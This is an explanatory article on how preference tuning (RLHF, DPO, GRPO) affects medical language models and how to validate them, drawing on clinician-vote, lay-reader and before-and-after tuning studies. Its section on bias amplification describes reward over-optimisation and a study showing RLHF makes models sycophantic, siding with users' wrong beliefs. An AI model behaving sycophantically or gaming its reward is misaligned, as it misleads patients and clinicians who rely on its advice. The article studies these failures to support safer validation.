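# How clinical language models should be validated after preference tuning

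## What is preference tuning, and what would a clinical validation gate test?

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements of which of two or more answers is better. It usually comes late in development, once the model can already write fluently and respond to questions. Developers also use it for medical assistants, both those that clinicians consult and those that patients consult directly. The judgements record which answer was chosen but not why. The choice may have depended on accuracy, or on tone, length or layout, so preference tuning can make a medical assistant better liked without making its advice safer or more accurate. A validation gate is a test that the tuned model must pass, against criteria set in advance, before it is released or replaces an earlier version.

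Suppose a group of clinics uses a language model to draft replies to patients' messages. A clinician reads each draft, edits it if needed and sends it. Sometimes the software offers two drafts and records which one the clinician picks, and after some months the developer tunes the model on those choices. One patient writes, ten days after a knee operation, that her calf is swollen and sore, and asks whether ibuprofen would help. Draft A is warm and thorough. It covers doses and stomach upset and suggests raising the leg. Draft B is three lines long and tells her to come in today because the swelling could mean a blood clot. Most clinicians would probably pick B. A few, at the end of a long day, would pick A, and their choices would go into the training data with the rest.

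### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The resulting base model does little more than continue text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B supplied the name, then continued with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences.

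Next, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model to imitate example answers, still one token at a time. The message assistant would learn from clinicians' past replies. Imitation teaches the model the form of an answer but gives it no examples of answers to avoid.

Preference tuning shows a model bad answers as well as good ones, since every comparison contains a rejected answer, and it works on whole answers rather than single tokens. The recipe that became standard comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers, collected rankings of model outputs on 33,000 prompts, and trained a reward model to predict those rankings. It then used reinforcement learning on a further 31,000 prompts to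 make high-scoring answers more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

A fourth stage uses reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, such as the result of a sum, or that a grader scores against a rubric (a written list of criteria).

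Developers now mix and repeat these stages. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 was trained on about a million example answers, then about a million preference pairs, then about 10,000 checkable prompts. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had most of its reinforcement learning on checkable problems first, and its developers added preference reward models only in the last stage, alongside more checkable problems. For several recent models, developers train nine or more specialist models separately, then train one final model to reproduce what the specialists do. "Before" and "after" preference tuning are therefore not always adjacent points in a model's training, so anyone measuring the effect of tuning has to name the two checkpoints (saved versions) being compared.

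### How a choice becomes a training signal

Most preference tuning rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores for the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 points gives about 95%. To build a reward model, developers typically take the SFT model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to score the answers raters chose above the ones they rejected.

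The formula uses only the difference between scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best model under the training objective. In a clinical comparison, one draft wins whether both overlook the clot or both catch it. Unless someone separately records whether the drafts caught the clot, the data do not distinguish these cases, so a reward score cannot serve as a safety threshold.

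With a reward model in hand, RLHF adjusts the assistant to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this expression, x is a prompt, y is an answer the assistant generates, r(x, y) is the reward model's score, and E is the average over prompts and answers. The symbol π stands for the assistant in training and π_ref for the fixed starting model, normally the SFT checkpoint. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities that π assigns to possible answers have moved from those of π_ref. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving, so a larger β keeps the assistant closer to its starting point and leaves less room to increase the reward score.

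The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the raters' preferences. It is accurate for answers like those the raters compared, but an assistant that drifts far from them can score highly for text nobody would want, a failure known as over-optimisation. The penalty measures only changes in probability, so it is no larger for dropping a warning than for an equally large shift in how the assistant greets people.

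Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best assistant's probability for an answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so that the total is 1. Turning that equation round expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities. Put into the Bradley–Terry formula, the rescaling term cancels, because both answers share a prompt. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), which training makes as small as possible:

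L = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

The chosen answer is y_w and the rejected one y_l (for "win" and "lose"), and π(y | x) is the model's probability of answer y given prompt x. The average now runs over the recorded comparisons. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, both measured against the starting model. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on the training update. For the clinics, the training set would be a table with columns for the message, the chosen draft and the rejected draft.

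### Reinforcement learning on checkable or rubric-scored answers

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics, is a widely used method for the fourth stage. The model generates a group of answers to the same question, a checker or reward model scores each, and the algorithm converts every score into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

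where r_i is the score of answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If four drafts earn 2, 3, 3 and 4 points on a rubric, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The full objective, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives in one formula, also caps the benefit from changing an answer's probability in a single update and subtracts the same KL penalty as RLHF. Older methods need a second network, typically as large as the assistant, to estimate how good an answer ought to be. The group average takes its place.

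These advantages are relative, like Bradley–Terry scores. If the rubric doesn't mention blood clots, the highest-scoring of four drafts that all miss the clot still receives a positive advantage.

The DeepSeek team applied the method to about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 answers to each. Afterwards the model's majority answer was right more often, but the share of questions it could solve in at least one of several attempts did not rise. Training had mostly increased the frequency of good answers the model could already produce. The mathematics results cannot establish whether medical tuning works in the same way. If it does, a tuned assistant may still be able to name a clot as the likely danger but mention it less often. A test would then have to measure how often the warning appears in ordinary use, because an exam question would show only that the model can produce it.

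Few clinical questions have an answer key, which explains the interest in rubrics. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), a project on decision support for hospital inpatients, clinicians first made blinded choices between pairs of answers and then curated a rubric for each case. Rubrics of this kind supplied both the reward in training and the score in evaluation. This saves effort, but a model trained to satisfy a set of criteria will tend to do well on them, and a fault that the criteria omit will go undetected in both training and evaluation. Scores can also be wrong. *DeepSeekMath* cites a mathematics dataset in which about 20% of the labels were incorrect, even though trained annotators had worked carefully.

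### Who supplies the preferences

Ouyang and colleagues relied on about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The contractors wrote some of the prompts themselves, but many came from OpenAI's customers, whose intentions they had to infer from the text alone. For a while they also marked answers as potentially harmful, but the researchers dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. Medical raters without clinical training are in a similar position. A patient is often the best judge of whether a reply is clear, kind and relevant to her question, but she cannot be expected to notice a missing warning.

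Clinicians can notice it, but they are few and have little time. Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2025) report in *Decoding large language models for radiology* that the amount of feedback RLHF requires from radiologists has so far hindered its use in radiology. Even clinicians' choices can differ from their own safety scores, as Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues found in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026). A clinician comparing two drafts also sees only the text, not what the patient does next.

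The shortage has led developers to model graders, language models that score or choose between other models' answers. Vahdati and colleagues describe one team that ranked machine-written chest X-ray reports automatically by comparing them with radiologists' own reports, and another that used GPT-4 to assemble preference pairs that taught a model to stop inventing comparisons with earlier scans. Invented comparisons are a good target for a model grader because they are visible in the text of the report. General clinical harm is harder to judge. *Fully Open Meditron* (2026) compares a model grader with a panel of 204 clinicians. The grader's agreement with the panel, corrected for chance, was 0.232, against an average of 0.320 for a clinician measured against the others. That is below average but well within the panel's range. On harmlessness, however, the answers clinicians chose scored 0.76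 points higher than those they rejected, while the grader's gap was 0.03. The grader's gap was smaller than the clinicians' on every criterion. On most it was between a quarter and two fifths of the size, but on harmlessness and fairness it was close to zero. Preference pairs from such a grader would show ordinary levels of agreement with clinicians but carry very little information about harm.

### The ladder of evidence

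Evidence about a tuned medical model can sit on any of four rungs.

| Rung | What someone measures | In the message-drafting example |
|---|---|---|
| Rater preference | Which answer raters choose | Clinicians pick the tuned model's drafts more often |
| Expert-graded quality | Errors, omissions and likely harm, graded against a rubric | Fewer drafts miss an emergency |
| Effect on a decision | What the user or clinician does after reading the answer | The patient with the swollen calf gets a same-day appointment |
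| Clinical outcome | What happens to patients | Fewer clots go untreated |

Improvement on one measure may not carry over to another. For example, raters can prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to its content, so a gain in preference may not mean a gain in graded quality. Raters preferred the largest version of InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and InstructGPT made up information about half as often on tasks where the source text was given. But RLHF also lowered scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and Ouyang and colleagues changed the training procedure to limit these losses. They also asked raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because the researchers cared most about those two qualities.

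Grading quality also has limits. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models*, reviewed how experts grade machine-written medical summaries and sorted the criteria into seven groups, including hallucination (content that the source does not support), omission, and bias or harm. Many of the rubrics come with too little detail about how they were created to judge their validity, and some projects used a single evaluator. Even a sound grade describes only the draft, not how it is used. The error in Draft A reaches the patient if the clinician trusts the software and sends the reply, but not if she spots the danger and rewrites it. Drafts of the same average quality can therefore lead to different decisions in a careful clinic and a rushed one.

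The gap between decision and outcome is partly biological and partly practical. The patient may not come in, the scan may be clear, or the clot may dissolve untreated. Serious events are also rare, so a study may need a great many messages to detect a difference. Elhassan and colleagues describe their rubric scores as proxies that do not measure downstream outcomes. The lower rungs are still useful because a developer can test a draft on them in days or weeks. A draft that fails there should go no further, although a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

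### What makes up a validation gate

A gate has five parts. The first is the version tested. For the clinics, this is the tuned checkpoint together with its instructions, its settings and any patient records it can read, since a change in any of them can change the drafts. The second is a comparator. Comparing with the checkpoint from just before tuning shows what the tuning did, and comparing with the version now in use shows what patients would gain or lose by the switch. The third is the measures. At least some must come from above the lowest rung, such as serious errors and missed emergencies as graded by clinicians who do not know which version wrote which draft. The reward model's score does not qualify, because training has already pushed it upward.

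The fourth part is the pass criteria. For example, the clinics might require that the tuned version add no more than one serious error per thousand drafts, with a stated level of confidence. They must write the criteria down before anyone sees the results, so that they don't loosen the threshold after a disappointing result. The last part is a named person with the power to stop the release, preferably someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch date.

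A benchmark score measures how a model did on a fixed set of questions. A gate may include it as one of its measures, but the score alone doesn't set a threshold or require anyone to act. A gate also differs from product approval, in which an outside authority decides whether a product may be sold for a stated use. A gate applies to one version of a model, and the developer or the hospital has to run it again whenever the model changes.

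## Do raters' preferences track clinical safety and accuracy?

If clinicians reliably chose the safer of two answers, a validation gate could rely on their votes alone. The largest test of this idea comes from MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation), a platform where clinicians compare and grade medical answers from language models. Elhassan and colleagues analysed 26,804 blinded comparisons by at least 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries. Clinicians rarely voted for an answer that they themselves considered more harmful, but many of their votes carried no information about harm. These data support a narrower conclusion than the one Elhassan and colleagues drew, which was that preference is a poor proxy for safety.

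### What the MOOVE clinicians chose

Each clinician saw two answers to the same clinical question without knowing which models had written them, picked the better one, and scored both on a rubric from −2 to +2. A score of −1 meant notable problems that could mislead, and −2 meant dangerous or materially misleading content. The study counts both scores as failures, so some failures are not serious errors. The answers came from 13 models, and the 9,236 questions ranged from one-line queries to long case descriptions. Some questions included images such as electrocardiograms (ECGs). The study examines the clinicians' votes but not how tuning on those votes affects a model.

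Because the same person voted and scored, Elhassan and colleagues could check each vote against the voter's own scores. They did so for the 5,168 comparisons with complete data, about a fifth of the total. The chosen answer scored lower than the rejected one on harmlessness in 4.0% of votes and on accuracy in 2.1%, which they call the contradiction rate. Their non-informativeness rate, which also includes ties, was 46.0% for harmlessness and 39.0% for accuracy.

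| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Tie | Chosen answer scored lower | Chosen answer higher, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 97% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% | 96% |
| Uncertainty management | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% | 93% |

Ties make up nearly all of the 46.0%. A tie may mean that both answers were safe or that both were equally dangerous, and ties are common on a five-point scale anyway. When clinicians saw a difference in harmlessness, they chose the safer answer 93% of the time. In 19.8% of votes, the chosen answer had no advantage on any criterion, but this figure also includes choices between two good answers.

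The 93% figure probably overstates how well clinicians' votes track safety and accuracy, because a clinician who likes an answer may score it generously on everything. Comparing votes with a second clinician's grades would be a harder test. Clinicians on MOOVE agreed with one another only moderately about harmlessness, and less about accuracy. The figure therefore shows that individual clinicians' votes were consistent with their own scores, but not that their judgments were correct.

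### Polish, completeness and length

To find out what drove the votes, Elhassan and colleagues fitted logistic regressions that predict the winner from differences between the two answers. They measured the fit with McFadden's pseudo-R²:

R² = 1 − ℓ(model) / ℓ(null)

Here ℓ(model) is the log-likelihood of the fitted regression and ℓ(null) is that of a regression with no features. A value of 0 means that the features don't help, and values closer to 1 mean better predictions. Harmlessness and accuracy together reached 0.551. Surface features (length, clarity and completeness) together reached 0.588. Refusals and advice to seek further care reached only 0.0002, but few answers contained either, so they could not have decided many votes. All the features together reached 0.731.

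The study presents this as evidence that surface features outweigh safety, but their lead is small, and each group of features predicts most of what the other does. Adding the surface features to the safety scores raises the fit by 0.180, from 0.551 to 0.731. Adding the safety scores to the surface features raises it by 0.143.

Clarity and completeness are also partly clinical qualities. Draft A, the reply to the patient with the swollen calf, is incomplete because it does not mention a blood clot, and a clear instruction to come in today is safer than a muddled one. Only length is clearly a surface feature, and the analysis does not separate it from the other two. The breakdown by specialty has the same problem. The surface group's share of the explained preference ranged from 54% in internal medicine to 66% in urology.

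Winning answers on MOOVE were longer than losing ones, and longer answers failed more often on harmlessness (49.7% against 22.6% for shorter ones). Length may not be the cause, since hard cases probably need longer answers, and failures also rose with the length of the question, from 22.0% to 36.9%. These rates are uncertain because all of them exceed 18.0%, the highest rate the study reports for any single model, which would be impossible if both analyses covered the same models and ratings. Across models, the correlation between preference and accuracy was 0.62 for short answers and 0.01 for long ones. Votes may therefore indicate accuracy fairly well for short answers but poorly for long ones, though both correlations are imprecise because they are based on so few models.

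*MedArena* (Wu, Wu et al., 2026) also found that raters tended to prefer longer answers, on a website where clinicians put their own questions to pairs of commercial models. Across 1,571 votes, preferred answers had a median of 4,386 characters and the others 3,804. Length had no clear effect once the analysis adjusted for which model wrote each answer and how it was formatted. Bold text still made an answer more likely to be preferred, while bulleted lists made it less likely. Half of the clinicians' evaluations took less than a minute.

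Voters gave a reason for only 153 votes, citing depth and detail in about a third of them and accuracy in about a fifth. This is weak evidence that clinicians value detail more than accuracy, because a voter who found both answers correct had no need to mention accuracy. The website doesn't collect separate grades for correctness, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that persuasive wrong answers may win too often.

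### Were the preferred models safer?

Elhassan and colleagues also ranked the models by votes and compared the ranking with failure rates. They report a correlation of −0.61 between preference rank and harmlessness failures, which would mean that better-liked models failed more often, since rank 1 is the most preferred. Their results table does not support this. It lists 12 of the 13 models, and the correlation calculated from those 12 rows is about +0.11, or about −0.06 using the preference score instead of the rank. Both values are close to zero, so the published rows show no clear relationship between preference and safety, but with so few models the uncertainty is wide (roughly −0.5 to +0.6 for the rank). The missing model might explain part of the discrepancy with the reported correlation.

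Other statements in the paper also fit the table poorly. The text refers to highly preferred models with negative mean scores on harmlessness and accuracy, but the only negative mean in the table is the accuracy score of Qwen VL Max, which ranked ninth. The conclusion contrasts the most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, which failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, with a "more conservative model" that failed in 7.2%. The table shows that rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was the second most preferred, and the confidence intervals for the two models' preference scores overlap. DeepSeek-Chat came third and had the lowest failure rate, 5.0%. The top three therefore included two comparatively safe models and the worst one, and a hospital could not have distinguished them by the votes alone.

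The models also answered different questions. Clinicians gave a failing score on harmlessness or accuracy to 89.9% of answers about ECGs, but to only 0.5% of answers in endocrinology. The five models in the table that handled ECG images have the highest accuracy failure rates, between 26% and 42%, while none of the other seven exceeds 18.4%. Part of the apparent difference between models therefore comes from the tasks, and Elhassan and colleagues warn against reading the table as a direct comparison. A few of the scores are also very imprecise. For example, the confidence interval for the mean accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B extends to 2.32, although the maximum possible score is 2.

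### How lay readers judge medical answers

Patients who consult an assistant directly have less to check its answers against. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how well lay readers notice differences in accuracy. They took 150 questions from an online health service, generated answers with GPT-3, and had four physicians judge each answer. Based on these judgments, they classed 56% of the answers as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. In the main experiment, 96 lay participants rated a random selection of these answers and of doctors' own replies, without being told who wrote them. *NEJM AI* published the work in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

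| Source of the answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Completeness and satisfaction (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 | 3.68 |
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 | 3.85 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy GPT-3 answers slightly below the high-accuracy ones on every measure, but no lower than the doctors' replies. The low-accuracy answers may have matched the doctors' replies because participants found both kinds of GPT-3 answer easier to understand. Length does not explain the result, because all three kinds of answer were about equally long.

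The "low accuracy" category included answers that most of the physicians had marked "maybe", so some were doubtful rather than dangerous. GPT-3 is also an old model, and the participants were only imagining themselves as patients. Someone who was actually sick might read more carefully or be more eager for reassurance.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer systems. It collected answers from GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 questions that members of the public had posted online. Five physicians gave the three models different scores for medical accuracy and potential harm, while ten lay readers rated all three favourably and saw little difference between them. However, the lay readers were asked about trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice, not about accuracy or harm. An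 easy but wrong answer could deserve a high score on the last two of those criteria.

*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) asked people how accurate they thought chatbot answers were. On average, they rated correct answers 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. These averages combine medical questions with ones on gardening and mathematics, and every answer included some indicator of the chatbot's confidence. The result suggests that people detect errors, but so weakly that a modest difference in tone or layout could hide them.

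Whether people follow advice is a stronger test than how they rate it. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) gave community health workers in India scenarios with a fairly clear right answer. They followed 84.7% of a chatbot's correct answers and 58.7% of its incorrect ones. With one version, framed around the health department, they followed 90.5% of its correct advice and 9.1% of its incorrect advice. People's ability to tell good answers from bad ones thus depends partly on how a system is framed, so a preference score collected under one framing may not hold under another.

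Lay readers also differ in what they expect from care. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) compared reactions in urban India to two chatbots, Verity and Max. More educated participants tended to prefer Verity, while less educated participants tended to prefer Max. Some people found Verity's advice to rest too passive because they expected a consultation to end in treatment and saw a prescription as evidence that treatment had begun. The behavior of a model tuned on such preferences would depend on which raters the developer recruited, and the model would learn to offer a prescription for every cold if those raters wanted one.

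### Why a small bias matters more in training

Leaderboards and training runs can use the same votes, but a bias in the votes does more damage in training. On a leaderboard, a slight bias towards polish may put two closely matched models in the wrong order, but it does not change their answers. Training pushes a model's answers towards whatever the reward favours.

Suppose raters weight surface quality and safety equally, so an answer's reward is the sum of its scores on the two. One edit to a draft adds headings and a reassuring opening but moves the warning about a clot further down. It gains 1.0 in surface quality and loses 0.2 in safety, a net gain of 0.8. Another edit to the same draft adds only a plain instruction to come in today, which gains 0.5 in safety. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters choose the first version over the second about 57% of the time, since σ(0.8 − 0.5) ≈ 0.57.

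RLHF weights each answer by exp(r/β). If the two edits were equally likely before tuning and β is 0.1, the polished one becomes exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20, times as likely as the safer one. Tuning therefore turns a 57–43 split among raters into a 95–5 split in the model's answers. No rater wanted a less safe answer; each valued safety exactly as much as polish, but polish was easier to add.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. Let g be 1 if an answer has some unwanted trait, such as a buried warning, and 0 if it does not. For a given prompt, tuning changes the frequency of the trait by

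E_tuned[g] − E_start[g] = Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / E[e^(r/β)]

where the covariance and the average on the right run over the starting model's answers. The trait becomes more common whenever it goes together with high reward, even if raters never reward the trait itself. The exponential gives extra weight to the highest-scoring answers, particularly when β is small, so a handful of very well-rewarded answers that have the trait can decide the direction. The starting model matters as well. If the trait appears in a share p of its answers, the change contains the factor p(1 − p), which is close to zero when the model almost always or almost never shows the trait. A model that already gives the warning nearly every time is therefore harder to spoil, unless the difference in reward is large.

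Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user's stated belief at the expense of the correct answer. For general-knowledge questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's own answer, they generated 64 answers that went along with the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then used a reward model to select the best of several answers from a model that had not gone through RLHF. As the number of answers to choose from increased, the selected answer agreed with the error more often on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

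Stronger optimisation therefore magnifies a signal whether it is sound or faulty. The experiment did not use medical questions, and the proof assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation, so the results are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size in a real system.

Bias can also come from the conditions in which raters work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that if those conditions shift raters' judgements consistently in one direction, the reward model may learn the shift along with the intended preference. For example, a tired clinician might pick the longer draft at the end of the day. One such vote matters little, but if most of the clinics' votes come in at that hour, the tuned assistant will tend to write the longer drafts that tired clinicians pick.

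### The case for clinicians' votes

Clinicians' preferences can still follow accuracy closely when one answer is clearly worse. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025) compared physicians' and a chatbot's answers to 70 real questions about medicines. Three evaluators with different levels of expertise preferred the physicians' answers in 97% to 100% of cases. They also found factual errors in 33% to 56% of the chatbot's answers, against 6% to 17% of the physicians'. The evaluators agreed far more on which answer was preferable (Krippendorff's alpha 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on which answers contained errors (0.49), so a vote may capture an overall judgement that raters find hard to itemise. However, two of the three evaluators also rated the physicians' language higher, so style and accuracy favoured the same answers, and the comparison provides little evidence about cases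 in which they conflict.

Raters can also have good reason to prefer the fuller answer. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, found that people often judged chatbot answers more complete and helpful than physicians'. Clinicians who checked the chatbot answers reported occasional inaccuracies but generally no major harmful errors. If both drafts are safe, it is good practice to choose the one the patient will understand, and some of the ties on MOOVE are probably choices of this kind.

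Votes can also teach a model to avoid dangerous answers if the data contain them. In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, a reward model depends on the average log-odds of the votes, so a strong preference counts far more than a weak one. A 55–45 split has log-odds of about 0.2, and a 99–1 split has log-odds of about 4.6. One pair in which clinicians almost unanimously reject the dangerous answer can therefore offset more than 20 pairs in which they slightly favour the polished one. A developer could include such pairs, for instance by pairing a draft that misses the clot with one of similar length and tone that catches it.

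Blinding matters when developers collect these votes. In a small side experiment by Shekar and colleagues, six physicians who did not know the source of the answers scored the chatbot and the doctors about equally, while three who knew gave the chatbot lower scores for accuracy, strength and completeness.

Elhassan and colleagues propose correcting clinicians' votes using the grades they gave the same answers. Where a clinician preferred one answer but scored the other higher on harmlessness or accuracy, they reverse the vote and then refit the ranking. This changed the order of several models. The correction cannot help with ties, which are far more common than contradictions, and it requires recorded grades. The clinics that draft patient messages would therefore need to ask for a quick harm score on each draft along with the choice.

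## What does preference tuning do to clinical decisions?

Measuring what preference tuning does to a model requires testing the same model before and after tuning. Votes like those on MOOVE cannot show this effect. Comparing two different products cannot isolate it either, because they also differ in size, training data and instructions. A handful of medical studies have tested models before and after tuning, and their results vary a good deal by task. Preference tuning improved answers to exam questions in one study and made little difference in others. In one study, it cut the share of cases with a correct initial diagnosis by more than half.

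None of these studies used clinicians' or patients' votes. Instead, the researchers paired an answer they had reason to think better, such as an exam key or a doctor's recorded decision, with one they had reason to think worse. Preference therefore matched accuracy more or less by design, and tuning on real votes would probably produce less favourable results.

### Five tasks and two small models

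In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) tuned two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B v2. They trained each model with SFT, chose the best checkpoint on a development set, and trained that checkpoint further with DPO. They then compared the original model, the SFT checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint on separate test cases.

For classification, the models distinguished urinary tract infections from cases where patients had pus cells in their urine but no symptoms. GPT-4 wrote these short cases and physicians corrected them. For clinical reasoning, the models answered medical board exam questions without seeing the options. In the training data, the correct option was the preferred answer and a random wrong option was the rejected one. Physicians graded the models' answers. For summarization, the models condensed synthetic discharge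 notes into two or three sentences. The two triage tasks used real messages from patients at Stanford's clinics, which the models sorted by urgency and by whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply. Training sets ranged from 300 to 4,500 examples.

| Task | Measure | Test cases | Llama 3: original → SFT → DPO | Mistral: original → SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | F1 | 200 | 0.63 → 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.73 → 0.97 → 0.97 |
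| Clinical reasoning | Correct | 410 | 7% → 28% → 36% | 22% → 33% → 40% |
| Summarization | Score, 1–5 | 300 | 4.11 → 4.21 → 4.34 | 3.93 → 3.98 → 4.08 |
| Triage: who should reply | F1 | 200 | 0.55 → 0.58 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.52 → 0.66 |
| Triage: urgency | F1 | 200 | 0.81 → 0.79 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.87 → 0.85 |

DPO brought a statistically significant gain over SFT in seven of the ten comparisons. The exceptions were text classification, where SFT had already left almost no room for improvement, and Mistral's urgency triage. (For Mistral's SFT score on who should reply, the abstract gives 0.52 and the results text 0.58. The lower figure fits the reported P value better.)

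Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word associations, while DPO's contrast between good and bad answers teaches a model subtler patterns, but they did not test this. The DPO checkpoint had also trained longer than the SFT checkpoint, which might account for some of the gain, although they ran each stage only until its validation error levelled off.

The reasoning gain is fairly convincing because physicians graded the answers and two graders agreed on 97.2% of them, but the better model still got 60% of the questions wrong. The summarization gain is less convincing because GPT-4 wrote the preferred summaries and also scored the final ones. The models may have learned to write more like GPT-4 without becoming better at picking out what matters.

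The triage tasks come closest to the work of the clinics that draft patient messages. One physician sorted all the messages, for training and testing alike, so the scores measure agreement with that physician. The study also left out ambiguous messages. The one about the swollen calf could well have been among them, since the question is routine and the danger appears only in passing. The F1 score itself has a further drawback:

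F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of urgent messages the model flags, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of urgent messages it misses. F1 gives a missed clot the same weight as an unnecessary same-day appointment. Llama's rise from 0.79 to 0.91 is an improvement, but the F1 score alone does not show how many emergencies the model still missed.

### Infertility treatment

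The most worrying result comes from *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025), a study from a fertility clinic in Chengdu. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train an 8-billion-parameter medical model on 8,201 patient records. For each patient, the model had to give the type of infertility, an initial diagnosis, one of 11 treatment strategies, one of 12 protocols for stimulating the ovaries, and a starting dose of the stimulating hormone, along with its reasoning. The researchers then tuned the SFT model further with two methods separately, direct preference optimization (DPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

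For DPO they used 1,678 cases, weighted towards rare treatments and towards those that the SFT model often confused. The preferred answer was the recorded decision, and the rejected answer was the SFT model's own output. GRPO used the recorded decisions directly, without any rejected answers, so it was not preference tuning. Its reward was a weighted score for matching the record:

r = 0.2 r_type + 0.3 r_protocol + 0.2 r_dose + 0.3 r_strategy

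A dose within 25 units of the recorded one earned full marks, and one within 50 units earned half marks. The initial diagnosis and the reasoning did not affect the score.

| Agreement with the record, 821 test cases | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility type | 92.57% | 92.20% | 92.57% |
| Treatment strategy | 73.81% | 75.03% | 76.49% |
| Stimulation protocol | 63.70% | 60.90% | 62.36% |
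| Average of these three | 76.69% | 76.04% | 77.14% |
| Initial diagnosis, at least one match | 87.45% | 41.29% | 89.40% |
| Initial diagnosis, all match | 16.08% | 4.63% | 20.32% |
| Mean error in starting dose (units) | 43.88 | 45.12 | 44.94 |

After DPO, the model chose the recorded treatment strategy in 10 more cases out of 821, but named at least one correct diagnosis in 379 fewer. Even the small treatment gain is doubtful, because the results table shows a fall from 49.18 to 46.62 in macro-F1, which weights rare and common treatments equally, although the text describes a rise.

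Liu and colleagues think the training signal was too diluted, because the answers are long and the preferred and rejected versions share much of their text, so the few words that matter have little influence. The way the pairs were chosen may have added to the problem. In 300 of the 1,678 cases, the SFT model's answer matched the record on both strategy and protocol but was still used as the rejected one. Most of the rejected answers probably also contained a correct diagnosis, since the SFT model gave at least one in 87% of the test cases. DPO would then have been making largely correct text less likely. A language model judged whether the diagnoses matched, so a change in how the tuned model phrased them could also explain part of the drop.

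Doctors compared the SFT model with the GRPO model, which had the best automatic scores, on 100 cases without knowing the source of each answer. They did not review the DPO model. They rated the SFT answers slightly higher for reasoning (4.17 against 4.08 out of 5) and for the feasibility of the treatment plan (4.21 against 4.09). Both effects were small (standardized differences of 0.22 and 0.25). Ratings for diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly. When the doctors picked the best of three answers, they chose the SFT model's in 51.2% of cases, the GRPO model's in 26.2% and the recorded plan in 22.7%.

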